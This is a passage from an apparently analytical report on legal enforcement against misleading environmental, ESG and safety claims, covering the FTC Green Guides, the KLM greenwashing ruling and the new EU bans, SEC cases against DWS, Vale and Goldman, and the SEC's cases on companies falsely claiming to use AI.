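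Under the Green Guides, an unqualified "green" is risky because it is so general that it implies more than the seller can prove. Courts take nearly the opposite approach to vague assurances to investors, such as Norfolk Southern's about safety. The FTC followed the Guides' approach against Volkswagen, listing "green" and "eco-conscious" as false claims in their own right, alongside the figures for nitrogen oxides. It has no equivalent guide for the word "safe", although it read Firestone's "The Safe Tire" in much the same way.

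The Guides give no advice on "sustainable", "natural" or "organic", partly because the FTC thought it lacked a sufficient basis to give any. In December 2022 the FTC opened a review of the Guides. Among other things, it asked whether "recyclable" should cover products that people can put out for collection but that nobody ends up recycling, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Seeks Public Comments on the Green Guides*. Companies asked for more time, and the agency extended the comment deadline to April 2023. Lawyers thought the FTC might turn the Guides into a binding rule.

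The FTC has not yet published a revised version of the Green Guides. Katten's *What Will the New FTC Do With the Green Guides* reports that most commentators expected one in 2024, and attributes the delay to the change of administration. The new version had not appeared by March 2025, according to Mon and Rogers's *What's Next for the Green Guides* (2025). The compliance website PolicyRisk lists the update as pending in 2026, so companies still work from the 2012 text.

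### What the FTC can collect now

The FTC brought the Volkswagen case under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it ask a federal court for a permanent injunction. For years courts had read this power to include refunds. The Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) calls Section 13(b) the agency's primary means of obtaining money for first-time violations.

The U.S. Supreme Court ended that practice in April 2021. A lower court had ordered a payday lender, Scott Tucker, to pay $1.27 billion for deceiving borrowers. The justices unanimously reversed the award, holding that Section 13(b) authorises injunctions but not restitution or the surrender of profits. The FTC can still seek refunds, but it must first win a cease-and-desist order in its own administrative proceedings, as Cleary Gottlieb's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) explains. It must then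 go to court under Section 19 of the Act and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. This last requirement adds something like a state-of-mind test to a law that otherwise has none. Volkswagen's conduct would surely have met that standard, but a merely careless claim might not.

The FTC can also seek civil penalties under what lawyers call its penalty-offence authority. If it has ruled in a contested case that a practice is deceptive, it can seek penalties from any other company that engages in the practice knowing of that ruling. The agency usually establishes this knowledge by sending the company a notice in advance.

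The FTC used its penalty offense authority in 2022 against the retailers Kohl's and Walmart, which had sold dozens of rayon textiles as bamboo. They had also advertised some as "gentle on the planet", according to State AG Report's *FTC Wields Penalty Offense Authority Against Walmart and Kohls Over Environmental Claims*. Turning bamboo into rayon requires toxic chemicals and produces hazardous pollutants. Kohl's agreed to pay $2.5 million and Walmart $3 million, which the FTC called by far the largest penalties in this area. The agency had warned both companies about such labels in 2010, as Constantine Cannon (2022) noted, and it alleged that they had mislabelled products since at least 2015.

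The penalties are small for companies of that size, and the case depended on unusually favourable circumstances. The FTC had already issued rulings about rayon sold as bamboo, and it could prove that both retailers knew of them. Its consumer protection director, Samuel Levine, said the retailers were paying for mislabelling the fibre. The lawsuit also covered their environmental claims, but without the bamboo label the agency might have had no basis for a penalty. When companies first make a new kind of false claim, there may be no earlier ruling that applies. The same problem affects the claims about AI products that the FTC later challenged at IntelliVision and Workado.

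An FTC order still exposes a company to harsher penalties for a second offence. The FTC pointed out in 2017 that a court could hold Volkswagen in contempt if it made deceptive environmental claims again. *AMG Capital* limits only the FTC, and Volkswagen's customers also had private class actions. Those settlements largely matched the agency's, and customers would probably have recovered much of their money without the FTC. Buyers who each lost a few dollars on a bamboo towel have less reason to sue and depend more on what a public agency can collect for them.

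## KLM's advertisements and the European Union's green-claims rules

Much of the evidence against the Dutch airline KLM's advertising came from the company's own explanations of how little its climate measures achieved. Unlike in the Volkswagen case, there was no hidden software, and critics needed no measuring equipment. In March 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled that 15 of KLM's statements had misled consumers, but the only payment it ordered was €18,211.53 in legal costs.

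The campaign group Fossielvrij ("Fossil Free") sued KLM in July 2022 over 19 statements. Thirteen came from "Fly Responsibly", which KLM described as mainly an awareness campaign. Three promoted CO2ZERO, an optional payment towards tree planting or alternative jet fuel. The other three promoted the Real Deal Days, a two-week sale during which KLM doubled customers' payments towards the fuel.

The District Court of Amsterdam (2024) accepted that KLM was trying to reduce its emissions. The judges wrote that an airline may advertise flights, publicise its ambitions and call something "sustainable" if it explains the term. They added that it does not have to warn customers that aviation is currently unsustainable. But they objected that KLM had made small or uncertain benefits look large.

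| KLM's statement | Misleading? | The court's reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Join us in creating a more sustainable future", on an airport billboard of a child on a swing | Yes | It did not explain what the benefit was or how flying with KLM contributed to it |
| Several measures, including offsetting, each reduce KLM's emissions | Yes | Planting trees does not reduce what aircraft emit |
| "CO2ZERO" and "Reduce your impact" | Yes | They wrongly suggested a direct link between a customer's payment and the impact of that customer's flight |
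| Alternative jet fuel is "sustainable" and "a promising solution" | Yes | The first word is too absolute, and any substantial use of the fuel was distant and uncertain |
| A first passenger flight on synthetic fuel was "an important milestone" | Yes | It was a single experiment, and KLM had no more such flights planned |
| The KLM group's emissions "have been falling steadily" | No | The accompanying figures supported the statement |
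| Passengers can always find ways to reduce their impact | No | It was not factually incorrect and made no claim |

The court also cleared a statement that called on the whole industry to act, and another that addressed business customers, whom these consumer rules do not protect.

The ruling on offsets has the firmest basis. KLM acknowledged that planting trees does not reduce its emissions and at best softens their effects, so its claim was wrong by the company's own account. The judges added that nobody could be sure the trees would remain standing.

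The ruling on alternative fuel is easier to dispute. KLM stated on its web page that the fuel made up less than 1% of its consumption and that such quantities produced only small reductions, so a patient reader would have learned the truth. The judges thought these qualifications were too weak to correct such a confident heading, although EU law assumes a reasonably well-informed and observant consumer who will often look for more information.

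KLM argued that its statements might lead people to choose it over another airline but would not change the mind of anyone who was thinking of flying less. This argument failed because choosing an airline is also a purchasing decision. The court found it plausible that green claims affect such decisions and did not require proof that they had swayed any particular customer.

### Why the court ordered so little

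Fossielvrij asked the court to ban the 19 statements and any similar ones, with a penalty of €100,000 for each breach. It also wanted KLM to write to everyone who had bought a ticket during a period of almost six months and to publish corrections in five national newspapers, but it did not ask for damages.

The judges refused to ban the statements because KLM had already dropped them "to sit on the safe side" and they saw no sign that it would use them again. They also refused to ban similar statements, because whether a statement misleads depends on its circumstances, and a vague ban could deter KLM from lawful speech, which would violate the right to free expression in Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. They did not order corrections either, because Fossielvrij had not shown that the old advertisements still influenced anyone's purchases, and the judges expected the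 press to publicise the case.

On this reasoning, a company can run a misleading campaign, withdraw it once someone sues, and keep the customers it gained. Fossielvrij did obtain a court finding that KLM had misled the public, which Kasky never obtained against Nike. Ben Smith, the chief executive of KLM's parent company, Air France-KLM, did not accept the criticism, saying of greenwashing, "It's something we strongly believe we don't do" (Insurance Journal, 2024).

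Fossielvrij, like Kasky, sued to advance a cause without having suffered a loss itself. Private plaintiffs can no longer do this under the UCL, but Dutch law allows a foundation to bring a collective action. The judges held that Fossielvrij had enough of an interest to sue because it wanted a ruling on what counts as misleading.

### The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive

The Dutch rules implement the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. A directive requires member states to write its provisions into national law, which their own authorities and courts enforce. This one covers any company that targets consumers in the EU, wherever it is based.

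Under the directive, most practices require a case-by-case assessment. A claim is misleading if it is likely to lead the average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and is either false or presented in a way that is likely to deceive that consumer even though the facts are correct. An annex, known as the blacklist, names practices that are unfair in all circumstances. An authority that proves a blacklisted practice does not have to show any effect on consumers' decisions.

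As under the FTC's rules, intent is irrelevant and a company needs evidence for its factual claims. But a European court considers whether a claim would mislead the average consumer, rather than a significant minority of consumers. A judge can decide this without a survey like Firestone's, according to the European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026), a set of non-binding explanations from the EU's executive body. The same document explains that annual sustainability reports usually fall outside the directive because they address investors. But the rules apply to a sentence from such a report if the company repeats it in its advertising.

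National law sets most of the penalties. Since 2022, a 2019 amending directive has required member states to allow larger fines when authorities from several countries act together against a widespread infringement. The maximum for these fines must be at least 4% of the company's annual turnover in the countries concerned, or at least €2 million if the authorities have no turnover figures. The EU's AI Act ties its largest fines to worldwide turnover. Fossielvrij's case against KLM was a private lawsuit, so it could not have ended in a fine. For a large airline, a fine of even a small fraction of 4% of turnover would have far exceeded the €18,211.53 KLM had to pay.

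### The new bans

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) added several green claims to the blacklist. Member states had to apply the additions from 27 September 2026.

The first addition is the generic environmental claim, such as "green", "eco-friendly" or "climate friendly". A company may use such words without further explanation only if it can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance. It can do so by meeting the standards of the EU Ecolabel or an officially recognised national equivalent such as Germany's Blue Angel, or by reaching the top level under another EU law, such as class A for energy efficiency. Otherwise it must specify the claim clearly and prominently in the same place. "Climate-friendly packaging" is generic, but "100% of energy used to produce this packaging comes from renewable sources" is specific.

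Unlike the FTC under its Green Guides, a European authority can act without proving deception. It only has to show that the claim was generic and that the company cannot demonstrate the environmental performance it claims. KLM's billboard would have failed this test unless the explanation had appeared on it. Words such as "sustainable" and "responsible" are even harder to justify, because they also suggest social benefits, which an environmental certificate does not establish.

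The directive also bans claims, based on offsetting, that a product has a neutral, reduced or positive effect on greenhouse gas emissions. In a European Commission example very like KLM's case, an airline may not call a flight climate neutral on the grounds that it invests in a reforestation project. The airline may still advertise the investment truthfully, and it may claim a lower climate impact if it has reduced the emissions from the product's own life cycle.

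This ban covers claims about products but not claims about whole companies, so an airline that stops advertising "climate-neutral flights" might try to describe itself as a climate-neutral airline. The case-by-case rules would still apply, as would the ban on generic claims if the airline did not explain what it meant. But the airline would have more room to defend this claim than one about a flight.

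A third ban covers sustainability labels, which are seals that promote a product or business for its environmental or social qualities, unless they come from a public authority or rest on a certification scheme. The scheme must publish its requirements, accept any company that meets them, and have a competent third party monitor compliance. A company may own the scheme behind its own label, but the monitor must be independent of the company. A company also may not make a claim about its whole product or business that is true only of a part, such as "made with recycled material" when only the packaging contains any.

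These bans weaken one of the Amsterdam judges' reasons for refusing a wider order. The judges said they could not define in advance which statements similar to KLM's would be unlawful, because that depended on context. A court could now more easily forbid an airline to call any flight climate neutral on the basis of offsets, since that claim is now unlawful in every context.

### Promises about the future

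KLM wrote that it was developing its own path towards the aviation industry's ambition of net zero emissions by 2050. Nobody could have disproved this statement in 2022. Under the new directive, a claim about future environmental performance is misleading unless the company has made clear, verifiable public commitments. The company must set out these commitments in a detailed, realistic plan with measurable targets, deadlines and the resources to meet them. An independent expert must check progress regularly, and the company must make the findings available to consumers.

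The rule lets an authority check a promise on the day the company makes it, by asking for the plan, the budget and the expert's latest findings, any of which the company may lack. The authority does not have to show that the executives never meant to keep the promise, which is roughly what American investors must show.

The Science Based Targets initiative, a partnership of non-governmental organisations, had validated KLM's emissions targets for 2030. The Amsterdam court gave this little weight because KLM had not based specific claims on the validation. A single validation would not satisfy the new rule either, because the rule requires regular checks. The European Commission suggests one every year or two.

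The expert may be a private auditor or consultancy that the company chooses. The directive requires the expert to be independent, competent and free from conflicts of interest, but it does not prescribe a method. A company could therefore look for a lenient expert, although it would have to publish the findings, which critics could examine. The rule is also not on the blacklist, so an authority must still show that the claim was likely to affect consumers' decisions.

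### Checking claims before publication

All these rules apply after a company has made a claim. In March 2023 the Commission proposed the Green Claims Directive, which would have required companies to have an independent verifier approve the evidence for an explicit environmental claim before publishing the claim.

The proposal drew on a 2020 study, carried out for the Commission, of 150 environmental claims from advertisements and packaging for a wide range of products. The study rated 53.3% of the claims as vague, misleading or unfounded, and found that 40% had no supporting evidence. The 53.3% includes vague claims as well as untrue ones, so it does not mean that half of all green claims were false. The 40% figure is more relevant to the proposal, because a verifier would have stopped claims that had no evidence.

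KLM's case illustrates the main argument for checking green claims before companies publish them. The court ruled 20 months after Fossielvrij sued. By then the campaign was over, and the judges saw little left to forbid. A verifier could have rejected the claim that offsets reduce KLM's own emissions before any customer read it. Advance checks would also have helped honest companies, which could have cited the approval if a competitor or campaign group challenged them.

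Opponents of the proposed Green Claims Directive objected to its cost and complexity. On 18 June 2025, the European People's Party, the largest group in the European Parliament, called for the proposal to be withdrawn because of its "overly complex" procedures, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Announces Intention to Withdraw EU Green Claims Directive Proposal* (2025). Two days later, the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal. A spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that the negotiations had moved towards covering some 30 million micro-enterprises, the smallest class of business, which conflicted with the Commission's aim of simplifying EU law.

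The burden on very small firms was a good reason to exempt them, but a weak one for abandoning checks on companies the size of KLM. The Commission seemed to recognise this. Packaging Gateway reported that the Commission left open a return to the proposal if the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, dropped its amendment on micro-enterprises. The Greens/EFA group in the Parliament argued that withdrawal would be a setback for consumers while false claims were multiplying.

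Negotiators on the Green Claims Directive cancelled their final meeting, scheduled for 23 June 2025. The proposal then stalled for over a year, and the Commission's programme for 2026 still listed it as pending, according to the European Parliament's *Substantiating and communicating green claims*. On 4 November 2026 the European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) proposed withdrawing the directive, along with other initiatives that had not won enough support from the Parliament and the Council. WKÖ (2026), the Austrian Federal Economic Chamber, welcomed the "definitive" withdrawal, and the head of its retail division said the law would have meant enormous extra work for Austrian shops.

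European companies now face strict bans but have no official procedure for proving that a claim is true. Gros (2026) criticised this combination in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing*, shortly before the bans took effect. A company with good evidence may keep quiet because it cannot be sure an authority will accept that evidence. Nike gave a similar reason for withholding its responsibility report. This uncertainty is smaller for a narrow factual claim, such as the share of renewable energy used in a factory, than for a comparison of two products over their whole lives.

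### National laws and enforcement

Member states had until 27 March 2026 to write the 2024 directive into national law. Some missed the deadline, and in June the European Commission described this work as still under way. A directive creates obligations for private companies only through national law, so consumers in countries that are late must rely on the older case-by-case rules, which were enough for the judgment against KLM.

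The directive has no grace period for goods already in shops. A retailer with old packaging can cover a banned claim with a sticker or correct it with a notice at the point of sale. National authorities decide which infringements to pursue first, and they may consider whether a company made reasonable efforts to comply. They have also agreed on a common approach to old stock. A company that left a few outdated boxes on a shelf is therefore less likely to face a penalty than one that began a new campaign with a banned claim.

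On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the underlying law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, with a regulation, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). A regulation applies directly in every member state, so companies and consumers would no longer have to wait for each country to pass its own version. The Parliament and the Council must still agree to the proposal.

### Claims about workers, fairness and safety

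The 2024 directive also covers some claims unrelated to the environment. It adds "social characteristics" to the product features that companies must not mislead consumers about. The preamble's examples include wages, safety at work, human rights, equal treatment and animal welfare. A European consumer authority could therefore use the directive against false statements like those Kasky attributed to Nike, if the company made them to promote its shoes.

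The new bans on generic claims and offsets, and the rule on future promises, apply only to environmental claims, but the ban on uncertified labels also covers social qualities. Suppose an AI company designs a "Fair AI" seal and puts it on its own recruitment app for job seekers. The directive's preamble gives equal treatment as an example of a social quality, so an authority could argue that the seal needs a certification scheme with independent monitoring. The company might reply that the directive concerns sustainability and that accuracy across groups of users is an ordinary technical property. The wording favours the authority, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

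An AI safety claim fits less easily among the social characteristics, but the same list of product features already includes risks and the results of "tests or checks carried out on the product". If a developer falsely tells European consumers that it tests every model before release, an authority can treat the statement as misleading under the case-by-case rules. The authority would have to show that the claim was likely to affect a consumer's decision, and the developer would have to produce evidence that the tests took place.

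A promise to make future models safe is harder to challenge than a promise to reach net zero, because the developer doesn't need a published plan, a budget or an independent expert before making it. An authority would have to show that the promise was misleading in some other way, such as with internal documents showing that the company had already decided not to do the work.

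## DWS and Vale: sustainability and safety claims made to investors

Regulators accused the German asset manager DWS and the Brazilian mining company Vale of misdescribing their internal practices to investors. DWS said that its analysts weighed environmental and social risks in their research, and Vale said that all its dams had certificates of stability. Outsiders could not test these claims the way the West Virginia engineers had tested Volkswagen's cars. DWS came under investigation after a former executive spoke out. The case against Vale followed a dam collapse that killed 270 people.

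### What DWS told clients about its research

ESG stands for environmental, social and governance matters, such as a company's carbon emissions or who sits on its board. DWS, which is majority-owned by Deutsche Bank, offered American investors two types of ESG product. Its "ESG dedicated" funds could buy only investments that met certain ESG rules. For its "ESG integrated" funds, staff only had to consider material ESG risks before making investment decisions. The SEC's case concerned the integrated products. Investors could not tell from a list of holdings whether staff had considered ESG risks, so they relied on what DWS told them about its process.

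The SEC order that settled the case, *In the Matter of DWS Investment Management Americas, Inc* (2023), describes these statements. From January 2019 the firm's website carried a policy requiring analysts to include material ESG matters in their valuation models, recommendations and research reports. DWS's American subsidiary repeated the requirement in replies to more than a dozen prospective clients. It also promoted its "ESG Engine", a tool that combined data from outside suppliers and graded thousands of companies from A to F. In December 2019 the subsidiary paid an investment magazine to publish an interview, headed "When ESG is in your DNA", in which a senior executive said that every DWS investment team used the engine to make decisions. The firm's reviewers had changed "every" to "most", but the published version didn't include the correction and nobody at the firm noticed.

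Some senior portfolio managers had never heard of the policy or weren't sure that it applied to them. The firm had no formal way to confirm that anyone consulted the engine. In 2018 and 2019 its ESG integration team had one employee, in Frankfurt, who occasionally checked research reports. Under the policy, supervisors were supposed to monitor the ESG comments in analysts' notes, but some said they lacked the resources and thought the ESG team should do it.

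In late 2020 a larger ESG team sampled research notes from that year. Only about 54% of the notes on shares and 21% of those on bonds and similar debt mentioned ESG. The firm left its policy online, kept giving prospective clients the same answers and did not try to have the magazine article taken down. It did not add a compulsory ESG section to its research template until September 2021.

DWS's *Statement following U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission Settlements* stressed that the order did not find that staff had ignored ESG factors, only that the firm lacked procedures to show consistently that they had considered them. This is a fair reading, because an analyst can consider a carbon risk, decide that it is trivial and write nothing. According to the order, nobody could tell from a note that did not mention ESG what its author had considered. In the SEC's announcement, an official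 went further than the order and said that DWS's staff "failed to follow" the processes the firm had marketed. But DWS's defence is weak for the notes on shares, because the firm's handbook had required each of them since March 2019 to document a company's "ESG & Controversies", and nearly half of the sample did not mention ESG.

The SEC brought the case under the Investment Advisers Act, which governs firms that manage other people's money. One provision forbids practices that operate as "a fraud or deceit" on clients, though the SEC only has to prove negligence. Another requires advisers to adopt and carry out written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations, so DWS's failure to check its own claims was itself a violation. The SEC later used the same Act against investment advisers that falsely claimed to use AI.

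DWS's subsidiary accepted a censure and a $19 million penalty in September 2023, without admitting or denying the findings. The $25 million total in the SEC's *Deutsche Bank Subsidiary DWS to Pay $25 Million for Anti-Money Laundering Violations* (2023) includes $6 million for an unrelated failure to guard against money laundering. The $19 million was large for this type of case. Earlier penalties over ESG procedures were $1.5 million for BNY and $4 million for Goldman Sachs's fund business, according to Stradley Ronon's *SEC Continues to Focus on ESG*. DWS's penalty went to the US Treasury, not to its clients.

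The penalty was small relative to the assets involved. The subsidiary managed about $70 billion in mutual funds and retail accounts at the end of 2021, excluding its dedicated ESG funds. At an assumed fee of 0.3% a year, if its ESG claims attracted or kept even 3% of that money for three years, they would have brought in about $19 million in extra fees. The order does not estimate how many clients chose DWS because of the claims, so it can't be used to determine whether the claims were profitable.

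### Desiree Fixler and the German fine

In August 2021 Desiree Fixler, DWS's former head of sustainability, alleged that the firm's annual report for 2020 had overstated how much of its money it invested using ESG integration. In May 2022 police raided the Frankfurt offices of DWS and Deutsche Bank, and DWS's chief executive, Asoka Woehrmann, resigned the next day, according to ESG Today's *Deutsche Bank's DWS Fined $27 Million for Greenwashing*. Prosecutors raided the firm again in 2024. The allegations and investigations hurt DWS's share price, according to Claims Journal's *Deutsche Bank's DWS Pays $27M in German Greenwashing Case* (2025).

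Frankfurt prosecutors fined DWS €25 million ($27 million) in April 2025. They said its claims to be a "leader" in ESG and to have ESG as "an integral part of our DNA" did not match reality, according to AFP's *German asset manager DWS fined 25 mn euros for 'greenwashing'* (2025). DWS accepted the fine and conceded that its marketing had sometimes been "exuberant". It had already set money aside, so the fine did not affect its results for that quarter.

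An American court would probably have treated the DNA slogan as puffery in an investor lawsuit, much as one did with Norfolk Southern's "safety is a way of life". The SEC mentioned the slogan but based its case on the policy and on what DWS said about following it. The German prosecutors targeted the slogans themselves, without alleging a deliberate lie. ESG Dive reported that the fine was for a "negligent infringement". DWS did not appeal, so no court ruled on whether a firm can be fined for such vague words.

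The prosecutors found that DWS misled investors between 2020 and 2023, according to The Irish Times' *Deutsche Bank's asset manager fined €25mn over greenwashing scandal* (2025). That period extends well past Fixler's allegations and the first raid. Volkswagen likewise kept advertising clean diesel after regulators began asking questions.

Before Fixler spoke out, DWS's own staff had counted the research notes that did not mention ESG, but outsiders could not see the count. The investigation succeeded even though the SEC made no finding on her best-known allegation, which concerned the annual report. The SEC instead penalised DWS's American subsidiary for other statements. DWS presents the lack of a finding as support for its financial disclosures, but the SEC's order does not discuss the annual report and so does not clear it.

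A whistleblower whose original information leads to SEC sanctions of more than $1 million can also receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. On a $19 million penalty, that would be $1.9 million to $5.7 million. The reward matters because people who accuse their employer may struggle to find another job in the same industry.

### Vale's stability certificates

Vale is one of the world's largest iron ore producers. In January 2019, its dam near the Brazilian town of Brumadinho burst, and the mine waste it had held back buried a company dining hall and destroyed part of the surrounding countryside. Vale had assured investors in its sustainability reports that all its dams had been certified as stable.

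The SEC sued Vale in April 2022, alleging that the company had manipulated several safety audits since 2016 and obtained numerous fraudulent stability certificates. According to the complaint, Vale had known for years that the dam fell short of international safety standards. The complaint also accused the company of relying on laboratory data it knew to be unreliable, hiding information from its auditors and removing auditors who might refuse to certify the dam. Vale denied the allegations and promised to defend itself vigorously, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Sues Brazilian Miner Vale Over 'False and Misleading' Claims* (2022).

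The German inspection company TÜV SÜD had certified the dam four months before it collapsed. The Brazilian Report described a lawsuit in Germany in which almost 1,200 people affected by the disaster alleged that TÜV SÜD had wrongly issued the certificate because it feared losing Vale as a client.

Vale's statement was true in the narrow sense that the certificates existed, but investors would assume that an independent engineer had reached an honest conclusion from reliable data. If the SEC's allegations were right, the statement was a half-truth because it left out how Vale had obtained the certificates. The Second Circuit's reasoning in the Norfolk Southern case, where a poor training course still counted as training, might have helped Vale. That reasoning is harder to apply to a certificate, because its whole purpose is to assure outsiders that someone has checked the dam.

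An AI developer could create the same problem by hiring an outside evaluator and withholding the developer's own worst test results. The developer could then truthfully announce that the evaluator had found no serious danger. Investors would need to know what the evaluator saw and whether the developer could replace the evaluator after an unfavorable finding.

The SEC accused Vale of more serious misconduct than DWS. According to NYU SEED, a database of SEC cases against public companies, the charges against Vale included Rule 10b-5, which requires scienter, and provisions that require only negligence. Vale agreed in March 2023 to pay $55.9 million, which the SEC's *Brazilian Mining Company to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle Charges* (2023) divides into a $25 million civil penalty and $30.9 million in disgorgement and interest. Disgorgement requires a company to give up what it gained from the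 violation.

Vale's market value fell by more than $4 billion after the collapse, and the settlement came to about 1.4% of that loss. This suggests that the threat of an SEC case could have added little to Vale's reasons for keeping the dam safe. If the company's managers believed that the dam would hold, neither the prospect of a settlement nor that of a fall in market value would have worried them much. The comparison does not show that the SEC asked for too little, because much of the fall presumably reflected lost production and compensation costs, which would have followed even if Vale had never mentioned its dams to investors.

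Boeing's September 2022 settlement with the SEC also concerned safety assurances around fatal accidents. After the first 737 MAX crash, the company issued a press release that pointed to possible mistakes by the pilots and the airline's mechanics. It did not mention that an internal review had already identified the plane's flight-control software as a safety issue, or that Boeing was redesigning it. Boeing's $200 million payment was more than three times Vale's, although Boeing faced only negligence-based charges. Unlike the DWS penalty, the money was to go into a fund for harmed investors.

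### Goldman Sachs and the problem of generic statements

Investors can sue without the SEC, but a 2023 ruling for Goldman Sachs made this harder when a company has spoken only in general terms. The bank had told shareholders that its clients' interests always came first and that it had extensive procedures for handling conflicts of interest. In 2010 the SEC accused it of selling a mortgage-linked investment, Abacus 2007 AC-1, without telling buyers that a hedge fund which had helped choose its contents was betting against it. Goldman paid $550 million to settle with the SEC. Shareholders also sued, arguing that the bank's assurances about conflicts had been false and had cost them money. *Third Time's the Charm* (Baker and Erroll, 2023) traces their lawsuit to the SEC's case and the publicity around it.

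They needed to sue as a class, in which a few investors sue on behalf of everyone who bought the shares during a certain period. Few shareholders lose enough to justify paying for a case of this size alone. A class would be impossible if each member had to prove that he had read and relied on Goldman's statements. Since *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court has allowed courts to presume reliance. In an efficient market the share price reflects public information, so anyone who buys at that price indirectly relies on what the company has said. The company can defeat the presumption by showing that its statement had no effect on the price.

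Goldman's share price had not risen when the bank made the statements. The shareholders therefore relied on a theory called inflation maintenance, which holds that a false statement can keep a price from falling to its proper level. Suppose a bank's shares trade at $100 while it assures investors that it manages conflicts of interest carefully. Regulators then accuse it of cheating particular clients, and the price drops to $90. The investors infer from the drop that the assurance had kept the price $10 too high.

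In 2021 the Supreme Court warned that this inference weakens when the original statement is generic and the later news is specific. In the example, investors learned about a particular deal, the likely fine and the damage to the bank's business. The shares might still have traded close to $100 if the bank had never published its sentence about conflicts, or had admitted in equally general terms that it sometimes handled them badly, so the $10 drop does not show how much the sentence added to the share price.

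The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit applied this reasoning in August 2023 and ordered the lower court to dissolve the class. According to Cooley's *Second Circuit Confirms That Corrective Disclosure Mismatch May Preclude Class Certification* (2023), the judges could not conclude that such generic statements had affected Goldman's share price, given how specific the later disclosures were. Because they based the ruling on the share price, they did not find that Goldman had told the truth or dismiss its statements as puffery.

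In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Second Circuit Decision on Class Certification* (2023), the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which represented Goldman, called the decision a roadmap for companies facing "event-driven" lawsuits, which shareholders bring after a disaster or scandal. The decision would have helped DWS more than Vale, because a dam collapse contradicts a statement that every dam is stable much more closely than a police raid contradicts a claim that ESG is in a company's DNA.

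The Goldman ruling does not restrict the SEC, which never has to prove that investors relied on a statement or that it moved the price. When a false claim does not affect a share price, enforcement depends heavily on the SEC's willingness to act. DWS's clients, for example, bought funds and accounts whose value did not depend on what the market thought of DWS's research.

### SEC enforcement in 2025 and 2026

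That willingness has declined sharply for cases against public companies. Randall (2026), in *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins*, reported 16 such actions in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. The previous low in a database going back to 2010 was 37. Cohen Milstein, which represents investors, counted about 80 cases in 2024 and 56 in 2025 in *How Recent Changes at the SEC Are Impacting Investors* (2026). By its count, Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC before the current chair, Paul Atkins, started 52 of the 56. The other figures below come from WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026).

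| Fiscal year | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All SEC enforcement actions | 583 | 456 | 348 |
| Actions against public companies and their subsidiaries | About 80 | 56 | 16 |
| Whistleblower awards | $255 million | $60 million | More than $158 million |

These figures do not separate claims about sustainability or safety from other matters. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the SEC attributed the decline to its deliberate turn towards fraud cases, which it said often take two years or more to produce results. If that explanation is right, the number should recover by about 2028.

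The change of priorities would affect a case like DWS's more than one like Vale's. According to Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), SEC leaders rank compliance failures below fraud, and a senior official said in 2026 that the agency was not looking for honest mistakes that a firm had corrected. DWS was at most negligent by the SEC's account, and it improved its procedures. The agency still says it wants to punish conduct like Vale's alleged manipulation of safety audits. Fund managers also still face some scrutiny. In fiscal 2026, the SEC carried out two sweeps against investment advisers over misleading regulatory filings.

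Corso (2026) reported in *SEC's Atkins Says ESG Fund Names Rule Is Under Review* that Atkins has also ordered a review of a rule against misleading fund names, which the SEC had aimed partly at funds marketed to environmentally minded investors. Some states now challenge ESG investing itself. Thirteen of them sued large asset managers, alleging that the firms colluded to raise coal prices, and settled with one in early 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *Securities Enforcement Roundup* (2026). American fund managers therefore face less risk from the SEC if they exaggerate their ESG work, but they also have less reason to advertise it.

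Two other changes in 2026 affect companies that settle with the SEC. Nutter's *Securities Enforcement Update* (2026) reports that in May the SEC dropped its policy, in place since 1972, of refusing to settle with anyone who publicly denied its allegations. A company can now pay a penalty over a false safety claim and still tell customers that the claim was true. In June, however, the Supreme Court let the SEC seek disgorgement without proving that investors lost money, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for June 2026* (2026). This helps the SEC when investors paid for a responsible process they did not get but still earned a normal return.

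The SEC generally has five years to seek a penalty, so a company that makes a false claim in 2026, during a lull in enforcement, could still face a case under the next administration. By then the agency may depend on employees who remember what happened and kept the evidence. The whistleblower awards in the table mostly reward tips from earlier years. An award requires sanctions of more than $1 million, and the median settlement with a public company in fiscal 2026 was $1 million, so many of these settlements would have been too small, on their own, to qualify a whistleblower for an award.

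## Delphia to Nate: the SEC's cases on false claims to use AI

In March 2024, six months after its settlement with DWS, the SEC (2024) announced penalties against two small investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, that had claimed to use AI in ways they did not. It relied on the Investment Advisers Act, as it had against DWS. Over the next thirteen months it brought similar cases involving a recruitment startup, an advertising-technology firm, a supplier of drive-through ordering systems and a shopping app. Most of these cases concern what a company said its software could do.

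| Company and date | Claim | Fact, according to the SEC | Main law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, March 2024 | Its algorithm learned from clients' data | It never used the data | Advisers Act (negligence is enough) | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions, March 2024 | "First regulated AI financial advisor" | It had no documents to support this | Advisers Act (negligence is enough) | $175,000 penalty |
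| Joonko, June 2024 | Its AI found diverse job candidates for more than 100 employers | The founder invented customers and revenue | Securities fraud, including Rule 10b-5 | Civil and criminal charges against the founder |
| Kubient, September 2024 | Its AI caught about 300% more advertising fraud than rival products | It had analysed no actual data | Securities fraud and lying to auditors | Former chief executive sentenced to a year and a day in prison |
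| Presto Automation, January 2025 | Its AI took drive-through orders without staff | Most orders needed human help | Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act (negligence is enough) | Order to stop; no penalty |
| Nate, April 2025 | Its AI completed online purchases without human intervention | The automation rate was effectively zero | Section 17(a) and Rule 10b-5; criminal securities fraud and wire fraud | Founder pleaded not guilty |

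### Delphia's client data

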